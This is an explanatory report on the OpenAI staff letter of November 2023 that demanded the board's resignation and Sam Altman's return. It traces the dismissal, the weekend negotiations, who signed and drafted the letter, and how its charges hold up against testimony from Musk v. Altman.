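# The OpenAI employee letter of November 2023: text, demands and signatures

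## The dismissal of Sam Altman and the three days before the letter

On 20 November 2023, employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published a letter to the company's board of directors. Three days earlier the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The signatories told the directors to resign, appoint new independent directors and bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit over the dismissal. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest corporate partner, if the board refused. Most of the staff had signed by that night, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman had an agreement to return within two days of the letter.

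### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) "benefits all of humanity". By 2019 its leaders had decided that the mission would cost billions of dollars in computing power, so they set up a commercial company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment and offer staff something like startup equity. OpenAI (2019) called the company "capped-profit" because investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter, which sets out the mission, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

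The nonprofit kept control through a small intermediate entity. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by the nonprofit and tax law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, traces the chain as it stood at the time of the dismissal. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which ran OpenAI LP as its general partner and also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore governed all of these companies. Microsoft and the other investors had money in the lower companies but, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, could not vote out the directors at the top, so anyone who wanted a different board in November 2023 had to persuade the existing one to leave.

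OpenAI's directors had a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the good of someone or something other than themselves. Directors of a nonprofit owe that duty to the organisation and its charitable purposes, which OpenAI's certificate of incorporation defined as research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". The Charter included a broader statement, that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Lawyers at Foley & Lardner thought that such mission statements, together with OpenAI's layered structure, may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided whether to dismiss Altman.

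Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the directors who removed Altman acted responsibly if they were worried that they could no longer supervise him as chief executive or tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. That concern would make dismissal a proper option for the board to consider, but it would not show that the directors had judged Altman correctly or handled his removal sensibly. The three also suggested that the employees' letter might have meant more if the employees had not had an interest in cashing in on a company reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

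OpenAI has since reorganised. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it still appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time.

### Six directors, then four

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three were independent directors, meaning that they were not employees or executives of OpenAI, and they held no equity in the company.

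In March 2019 the board had five members from outside the company and three from inside. Several outsiders later left, including the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and by November 2023 the board had three of each. The bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. This required four of the six directors, so the three independent directors needed a fourth signature from someone who worked at OpenAI.

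Altman's dismissal came from Sutskever. On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The document is among the exhibits from a later trial that Field (2026) described in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, for the technology site The Verge. The public learned of the decision the next day. The four signatories then made up the whole board, and the staff addressed their letter to them.

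### Friday 17 November

Brockman posted an account of the day that evening, and Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed it in full. On Thursday night Sutskever had texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 p.m. Sutskever texted Brockman asking for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent the link. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. Murati had known since the night before, but as far as Brockman knew, the rest of the management team found out only afterwards. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Microsoft was notified about a minute before the public.

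In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published on its website, the board said it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the directors in overseeing the company. The statement contained no example of anything Altman had hidden or misdescribed. Sutskever had given the independent directors a long memo of complaints about Altman, based partly on material from Murati, but the public learned of it only later.

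With so little information, people guessed at the board's reasons. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, tried to rule some out in a memo to staff. According to a timeline by Fortune (2023), which took the memo from Axios, Lightcap wrote that the board had not acted over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication. Lightcap was not a director, so the memo is better evidence of what executives were telling employees than of the four directors' reasons.

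Altman lost both his job as chief executive and his seat on the board that Friday. The board wrote only that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman of the board" and would keep his role at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman said Sutskever had told him that he was being removed from the board altogether. The board's statement supports his account, since the list of directors near its end has four names and his is not among them. He resigned as president within hours, though nobody had fired him from that post. Bloomberg's *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) had reported the resignation by 8:22 p.m. Eastern time, 5:22 p.m. in San Francisco. The letter's later demand to "reinstate" the two men could therefore mean giving back executive posts, board seats or both.

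Others followed Brockman the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. The other two were the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

Murati served as interim chief executive for about two days. When the board appointed her, it said it had "the utmost confidence" in her and promised a formal search for a permanent chief executive.

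### The weekend talks

The Verge reported that by Saturday the board was discussing a return with Altman, and the New York Times reported, citing three anonymous sources, that he and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company to investors. On Sunday 19 November the two went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. By then several OpenAI executives, including Murati, were pressing for a new board.

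The best record of how the talks ended is the 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening into Monday morning, which became evidence at the trial. As Field recounts them, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had answered that it did not work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". By then Murati had used her own authority as interim chief executive to rehire Altman, and she confirmed to him that D'Angelo knew. The rehiring made no difference, because the board had authority over the chief executive and was about to choose another one.

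Later Altman asked whether things were going in a good or a bad direction. "Directionally very bad," Murati replied. "Sam this is very bad." Altman asked to join the meeting, but Murati said the directors did not want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help, and asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". That private message is Altman's description of the talks, not an admission by a director, but it suggests he had thought a return was close. Murati told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her but a "rando twitch guy".

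She meant Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft* reports that the technology site The Information broke the news of Shear's appointment as interim chief executive on Sunday, citing a statement by Sutskever to the staff. Sutskever was evidently still speaking for the board, hours before he signed the letter against it. In a second statement that Sunday, the directors defended the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This went a little further than Friday's statement but still gave no example. Murati wrote to Nadella, apparently about this second statement, that she was not putting her name on it.

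Field places the "very bad" exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning but gives no time zone. It cannot have been 2:30 in San Francisco, because Nadella had publicly named Shear before midnight there. The exchange therefore took place on Sunday, California time.

### Microsoft's announcement

Nadella's post appeared just before 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 November, according to OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023). Microsoft's own copy, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), is dated 19 November because it was still Sunday on the west coast. In it, Nadella wrote that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would be joining Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team", and he promised to move quickly to get them the resources they needed. He also affirmed Microsoft's commitment to its partnership with OpenAI and said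 he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

This was awkward for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and now proposed to employ the two men OpenAI's board had just pushed out. The post did not say who the "colleagues" were or how many Microsoft would take; the assurance of jobs for all OpenAI staff appears in the letter. Altman wrote two days later that he had decided to join Microsoft "on sun evening". That fits the "plan b" of the texts, though Altman does not say what the plan was in the messages Field quotes.

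By Monday morning some of the press was treating Altman and Brockman's move to Microsoft as done. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote that the two men "now work for Microsoft", though Nadella had written only that they would be joining. OpenAI had its third chief executive in four days. The four directors were still in office, and Shear's appointment was the only result of the weekend's negotiations that the staff could see.

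### Where the later record comes from

Much of what is now public about that weekend emerged from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying that mission. Lawyers took depositions (sworn pretrial testimony recorded in a transcript) in 2025, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Sutskever and Brockman were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and jurors also heard from Toner and McCauley, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that Murati, in recorded testimony, accused Altman of telling different people opposite things.

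On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge, unanimously found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer announced an appeal, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the board had been right about Altman. The witnesses testified under oath, but about events at least two years earlier, and several had reputations to protect. The text messages date from the weekend itself, so they are more reliable than memory where the two conflict over the order of events.

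## What the letter says, who wrote it and how it became public

The employees' letter has six paragraphs and fewer than 400 words. They addressed it to the board, using "you" throughout, and didn't single out any of the four directors. Wired printed the full text in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

### The six paragraphs

The signatories began by calling OpenAI "the world's leading AI company". They wrote that its employees had built the best models, along with products used by millions of people, and that their work on safety and governance "shapes global norms". Until now, they added, the company had never been in a stronger position. The letter's opening paragraph credits OpenAI's success entirely to the staff and does not mention Altman.

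In the second paragraph, the signatories wrote that "the process through which" the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director had put all of this work at risk. They added that the directors' conduct had made it clear that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". These complaints are about how the board acted, and the signatories did not write here that dismissing Altman was the wrong decision, though their demand at the end implies it. They also described what happened to the two men fairly exactly, writing that the board had "terminated" Altman but had removed Brockman only as a director.

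The third paragraph gives the signatories' account of the weekend. When the news broke, OpenAI's "leadership team" moved quickly to steady the company, listened to the directors' concerns and tried to cooperate with them. It asked many times for specific facts behind the board's allegations, but the directors never supplied "any written evidence". The signatories wrote that the leadership team gradually realised the directors could not do their job and were "negotiating in bad faith", but gave no example of the bad faith.

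In the fourth paragraph, the signatories say the leadership team had suggested that the directors resign and put "a qualified board" in their place, as the best way to serve the mission, the company, its stakeholders, its employees and the public. By this account, the executives had asked for the board's resignation before the staff did. The proposal as described did not include Altman's return.

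In the fifth paragraph, the signatories gave two reasons for thinking that the talks had failed. First, they said that within two days of dismissing Altman, the board had "again replaced interim CEO Mira Murati", against the company's interests. The "again" is clumsy, because the board had replaced Murati only once, in its second change of chief executive in three days. Second, they said that the directors had told the executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories attributed no other quotation in the letter to the board, and they did not identify the speaker.

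The last paragraph is the longest, at more than a quarter of the text. The signatories repeated that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care". They said they might therefore resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested directors such as Bret Taylor, whom Wired described as a technology veteran with close ties to Altman, and Will Hurd, a politician who had served on OpenAI's board.

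All the staff's own demands are in that final sentence, after the word "unless". Their wish for Altman's return first appears in the letter's closing words.

### Who the "leadership team" was

Three of the letter's six paragraphs describe what the leadership team did and heard, but the signatories named none of its members. The Associated Press, in a report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, took "leadership team" to mean "the company's remaining executive team", the executives still in their posts after Altman and Brockman had gone. This reading fits Sutskever's deposition of October 2025, in which he said the exchange about destroying the company took place at a meeting between the directors and "the executive team". Murati belonged to that group as chief technology officer, and Lightcap presumably did as chief operating officer.

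The signatories had a practical reason to write about the executives in the third person. The executives knew first-hand what the directors had refused to hand over and how they had negotiated, but the hundreds of engineers, researchers and office staff who signed had not been in the meetings with the board. By signing, these employees vouched for events they knew only second-hand.

Some of the executives also signed, and so praised their own conduct in the third person. Murati is the clearest case. Field calls her "the very first signatory" and notes the oddity that the letter includes a protest against her own replacement. The Standard reported that, in her testimony for the trial, Murati said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the dismissal, so she could speak from experience on that point.

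The opening of the third paragraph, "When we all unexpectedly learned of your decision", fits Murati much less well. She had known since the night before the announcement, and Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, so at least two signatories signed a sentence that was untrue of them. Most likely somebody wrote it to describe the staff's general experience, and neither of the two asked for a correction.

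InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* concluded from these passages that the leadership team was behind the plan to bring Altman back. That is probably right, given that Murati had rehired him on her own authority on Sunday, but the signatories credited the executives only with the idea of a new board.

### What the signatories left out

The board had given one reason for the dismissal, that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the directors. The signatories objected that the board had produced no written evidence for this, but they never wrote that it was false. This may have made the letter easier to sign, because employees who didn't know whether Altman had misled the directors, or even suspected that he had, could still agree that the board should have explained itself.

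The signatories did not praise Altman or argue that he was a good chief executive or that OpenAI needed him in particular. They named him three times: as the man the board dismissed, as a head of the new Microsoft unit and as the man the board must reinstate. They argued only against the directors, whom they called incompetent or incapable in three separate paragraphs, and did not explain why the board's unfitness meant that Altman had to return.

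The letter mentions safety once, in the first paragraph, as part of the work that the signatories said the board had jeopardised. They did not discuss whether Altman's removal would make OpenAI's technology safer or more dangerous. They used the word "mission" four times without saying what the mission was, and they did not mention the Charter or its duty to humanity. The omission matters because they quoted the directors' remark about destroying the company as if it were obviously wrong. The remark seems absurd to a reader who thinks of OpenAI as a business, but it is at least arguable under the Charter, because the nonprofit's duty was to its purpose and the company was a means to that purpose.

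The signatories wrote "imminently" and set no specific deadline for the directors to answer. This also left the signatories without a fixed date on which they would have to resign or back down.

The letter also does not mention money, and the closest it comes is the word "stakeholders". At the time, employees were selling shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the start of December, and the buyers had not yet paid. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

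Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who did not sign, later said he agreed that the directors should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, in particular that the signatories had not called for the new board to be independent. They had asked for two lead independent directors but did not say how many others should sit on the board, or whether those others could be executives or investors.

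### Publication and surviving copies

The letter became public on the morning of Monday 20 November, when the technology journalist Kara Swisher posted it on X with the words "Breaking: 505 of 700 employees @OpenAI tell the board to resign". Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduced the post. CBS News wrote that Swisher was the first to put the letter online, and Fortune (2023) also credited her post. Other outlets got the text from Wired, including Neowin, whose *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* put the number of signatures at nearly 500. Wired may therefore have had an earlier copy than Swisher, but the number is rounded, so we can't tell from it who published first. Wired reported only that the letter was released shortly after Sutskever publicly expressed regret.

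Several newsrooms had their own copies of the letter. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quoted from a copy with more than 500 signatures. The copy ABC News obtained had nearly 600, according to Zahn (2023) in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. The Associated Press also had a copy but could not independently confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee. A company spokesperson told the agency that the board had received the letter, which makes the document authentic even if some individual signatures remain in doubt. None of the four directors answered the agency's calls and emails.

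The text hardly varies between versions. Neowin's copy matches Wired's word for word, except for a colon instead of a comma after the greeting, but Neowin copied from Wired, so this is weak evidence that Wired's version is accurate. The passages FOX Business quoted from its own copy are better evidence. They also match Wired's version, including the spelling "judgement", which CBS News marked "(sic)" because Americans usually write "judgment".

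Employees kept signing the letter after it became public. Wired counted 738 signatures by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time that Monday. Some reports give 500 signatures and others 700 because they describe the same letter at different hours.

The few real discrepancies are quoting errors. The most misleading is in InformationWeek, which quoted the signatories as asking for facts behind "our allegations". They had written "your allegations", meaning the board's, and the error makes it sound as though the staff or the executives had made the accusations. InformationWeek also ended its quotation about the directors' incapacity before the charge of negotiating in bad faith, without marking the cut.

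### Who wrote it

The letter has hundreds of signatories and no named author. The signatories complained about Murati's replacement and referred to a "newly announced" Microsoft unit, which Nadella had announced just before midnight on Sunday, San Francisco time. The final text must therefore date from after that announcement. Wired reported that some of the staff stayed up all night debating what to do after learning that Altman was not coming back. By 8:39 on Monday morning in San Francisco, the time on Shontell's article, more than 500 people had signed. Somebody finished the final version and the first 500 people signed it in less than nine hours, mostly at night.

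An earlier version of the letter may have existed. In overnight texts, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off artificial general intelligence (AGI). Field does not give the hour of this exchange. If it took place before Nadella's announcement, Altman was asking about a draft without the final Microsoft passage, or about another letter. Either way, he knew of a staff letter before the board had it and was discussing with Murati, the interim chief executive, when to use it. This is evidence against the idea that the staff acted without any contact with Altman, although many of them may not have known about the exchange.

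Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* draws on more than 300 interviews. This report takes Hao's account from a Chinese-language article on the book, China Entrepreneur magazine's *How did the CEO dismissed for "lack of trust" return to the board?* (2026). Early on Monday Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning, explaining, "Ilya signed our petition." "Our" might mean that Murati had helped to write it, or only that she and her colleagues had all signed.

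Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, made a different claim. She wrote on Monday morning that a petition was circulating inside OpenAI "which I understand one of the VC firms helped draft". Her article names three venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI: Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital. It does not say which of them she meant, who had told her, or how much of the text the firm had supplied.

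The claim is plausible. Shontell explained that these investors could lose everything they had put into OpenAI if the staff followed Altman to Microsoft, and that they could not back a new company of his while he worked there. Thrive was also leading the purchase of the employees' shares. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that at least one investor, Vinod Khosla, had openly called on Shear to quit by Monday afternoon. But having a motive does not prove authorship, and Shontell's remark is a single sentence based on an unnamed source.

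An investor could not have written the letter without inside help, because the account of the weekend had to come from people who had dealt with the directors. The promise of jobs for every employee was not in Nadella's announcement, so it must have reached the drafters from Microsoft or from someone in touch with it. Most likely several people contributed, with executives supplying the facts and perhaps an investor or a lawyer supplying some of the wording. Few machine-learning researchers would use the corporate governance term "lead independent director" unprompted, although any of the executives might have known it.

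Neither Field's account of the trial exhibits nor Shontell's article names anyone who drafted the letter. It is also unknown whether Altman had read the text when he asked Murati about sending it, and whether the text changed after any of the first 500 people signed it.

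## The letter's charges against the board, checked against the record

The signatories never set out their complaints as a formal argument, but they add up to one. The conclusion is that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Four claims of fact support it:

- The directors made allegations against Altman and gave no written evidence for them.
- The directors negotiated in bad faith.
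- The directors replaced Murati as interim chief executive against the company's interests.
- The directors told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

The evidence from *Musk v. Altman* allows a better test of these claims than most signatories could make. Sutskever, whose testimony matters most here, told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

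### Written evidence for the allegations

The directors did give reasons in writing. In their Sunday memo, which Deccan Herald (2023) quoted, they wrote that Altman had "lost the trust of the board of directors" and that they could not do their job without removing him. They did not explain in the memo what Altman had done.

People with far more leverage than the staff also struggled to get an explanation from the board. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the dismissal, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, reportedly told people close to OpenAI that he would not stay unless the board explained its reasoning to him in writing.

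Yet written evidence existed. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots. On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which his lawyers still have.

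The signatories were therefore right if they meant that the directors had shown the staff no evidence. But evidence existed, and at least two of the signatories knew it. Sutskever had written the memo, and by his account Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in it.

The memo was long but weakly sourced. For several complaints, Sutskever relied only on Murati and did not check what she told him. For instance, he wrote that Altman had lost his earlier job as head of the startup investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but did not know whether they had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

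The most serious example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Sutskever reported that Altman had misled Murati about whether the model needed to go before the safety board, a joint body that reviewed models before release. The question depended on the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive who dealt with legal matters, but Sutskever had not asked him. Sutskever also did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he testified, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said the affair had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

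Murati, the original source of the second-hand evidence, later backed it under oath. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said, "Not always." The independent directors had also spoken to Murati themselves, so they did not depend entirely on Sutskever's version of her complaints.

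The journalist Keach Hagey, in a book on the affair quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), gives one reason the directors kept the evidence back. They felt they could not reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. Other staff needed protection too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) cites a person familiar with the directors' thinking, who said employees had approached the directors warily, afraid of what might happen if Altman found out.

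This explains why the directors withheld the screenshots. It does not explain why they withheld everything. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published part of McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
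- He failed to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review.

McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots about the last of these. But at least three of the others arose in the directors' own dealings with Altman: the stalled search for a safety expert, the ChatGPT launch and the alleged remark about Toner. The directors could have described those three in a page without exposing anyone on the staff.

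The directors seem to have worried about giving a partial account. During the talks, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, and Bloomberg's sources said the directors feared this would make one incident look like the whole reason for firing him. That fear was reasonable, but it was a reason to name several incidents, and they named none.

The directors were more open in conversation, at least with Murati. In a message quoted by Field, she texted Altman overnight that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So at least one member of the leadership team had heard the case against Altman before the letter came out. This doesn't contradict the signatories' complaint, which was about *written* evidence, but a reader of the letter would be unlikely to guess that the directors had explained themselves to its first signatory.

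### Bad faith in the weekend talks

A party negotiates in bad faith if it takes part in talks without intending to reach agreement, or deceives the other side about what it is doing. The signatories gave no example, so the charge can only be judged by what has become public since.

The evidence most favourable to the signatories is Sutskever's testimony that, on the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The letter does not mention the proposal, and most signatories cannot have known about it. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He recalled a call on which Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and said the discussions ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal,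 but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

If that is right, the directors were considering giving OpenAI's leadership to a competitor the same weekend they were discussing Altman's return, which makes it easier to understand his complaint that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back." But considering an alternative doesn't mean they were negotiating in bad faith. They had announced on Friday that they would look for a new chief executive, and Altman was keeping his own options open with investors and Microsoft.

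The known details of the bargaining also suggest that it was real. Apart from the proposed apology, Bloomberg reported that Altman wanted a statement from the board absolving him of wrongdoing and that the directors refused. On Sunday afternoon, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow et al., 2023) described a deadlock over his role and the make-up of the board. These are substantive disagreements, and either side could have refused to move in good faith. But a board that was only playing for time could have left much the same record, and nobody has published minutes that would settle the question.

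The executives' demands were also unusually hard to concede. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman to return and for the board to resign. The directors could hardly show good faith by agreeing to that on demand. They also had grievances. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

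This evidence does not prove the charge. The Anthropic talks are the best support for it, but the account of them relies on the memory of one director who opposed them.

### The replacement of Murati

The directors replaced Murati within about two days of appointing her. It is harder to establish that this was "against the best interests of the company", as the letter charges.

There is a decent case for the letter's complaint about replacing Murati with Shear. Murati knew the company and its staff, and the directors had declared their "utmost confidence" in her on Friday. Shear was an outsider who arrived when the staff were already angry. Whatever his abilities, a second change of CEO in three days was bound to make OpenAI look less stable.

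The directors' problem with Murati was that she was working to undo their decision to dismiss Altman. Capital Brief's *Altman will not return to OpenAI, Emmett Shear to be interim CEO* records that Bloomberg first reported her plan to rehire Altman and Brockman, and The Information then reported that Shear would take over. The board could have kept her as interim chief executive only by giving way on Altman or by persuading her to drop the plan.

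Murati accepted the post with reservations. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought this was backwards, because Murati's own support would have made the decision legitimate to the staff. She called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" in the days after the dismissal.

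Whether Shear's appointment harmed OpenAI depends on whether Altman should have come back. People who think he should have will see the appointment as further, needless harm, while those who think the dismissal was right will see it as the only way to uphold that decision. The charge already assumes that the signatories were right about Altman, so they cannot use it as independent evidence against the board.

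### Murati as source and signatory

Murati appears in the letter only as a victim of the board, but she had also done a good deal to bring about Altman's dismissal. Her complaints about him went back at least to a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with him, in which she wrote that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn". A year later she was giving Sutskever material for his memo. Sutskever testified at the trial that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced its own concerns.

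Hagey writes that the directors had counted on Murati to calm the employees while they looked for a chief executive, and that she led the revolt instead. This was possible because the directors had kept quiet about her role as a source. The employees had no way of knowing that the directors were protecting someone who was helping to organise the campaign against them. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She told the court that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered.

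The Decoder reported that Murati later denied any involvement in the firing. Her denial may be true in a narrow sense, since she had no vote and Sutskever did not claim that she had asked the directors to act, but it is hard to accept if "involvement" is read more broadly.

In her deposition, which jurors watched in May 2026, she stood by her criticisms of Altman and called them "completely management related". She said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she still wanted him back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She repeated the point at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco that June, saying that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated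 if she had not acted quickly once she saw what the decision might do to it (ifeng Tech, *Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's dismissal*, 2026). She said her aim throughout was to provide continuity and stability.

A person could consistently think that Altman managed badly and that sacking him overnight would wreck the company. Her signature on the complaint about missing evidence is harder to defend, because she had supplied written evidence herself and the directors had explained their reasons to her. She might answer that the directors owed the evidence to everyone, not only to her, but she could have told her colleagues part of it herself.

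### The remark about the company's destruction

The signatories attributed the remark about OpenAI's mission to the board as a whole, but Sutskever attributed it to Toner in his deposition (transcript, p. 304). He said the executives had argued that OpenAI would collapse if Altman did not return and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and thought she had put it even more directly.

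Toner gave her version, not under oath, in a December 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Kanebridge News reprinted as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said she had been answering a lawyer for OpenAI, who claimed that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart and that it would be illegal for them not to resign immediately. She replied that the company's collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". She considered the warning an "intimidation tactic".

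The two accounts differ over who provoked the remark. They may describe the same exchange, since the Journal also reports that executives were in the room, and the lawyer could have been speaking for them. There is no dispute that Toner made the remark. The signatories quoted her almost exactly but did not mention the argument she was answering.

Saying that the loss of the company could be "consistent with the mission" means only that OpenAI's purpose might survive it, not that the directors wanted the company to fail. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that building artificial general intelligence is not itself OpenAI's mission. A nonprofit meant to benefit humanity might have to let its company go under, for example if that were the only way to stop the company from releasing something dangerous. Toner told the Journal that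 she had been trying to say something like this: OpenAI's continued existence was not, by definition, necessary to the mission. Even Sutskever accepted that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which losing the company would be consistent with the mission.

If directors breach their duty whenever the company falls apart, as the lawyer argued in Toner's account, then the company's survival has become the nonprofit's purpose. Directors can still breach their duty of care by recklessly destroying a charity's main asset, and a more careful lawyer could have argued that. But that argument would require examining how the directors had acted, and it would not make resignation their only lawful choice.

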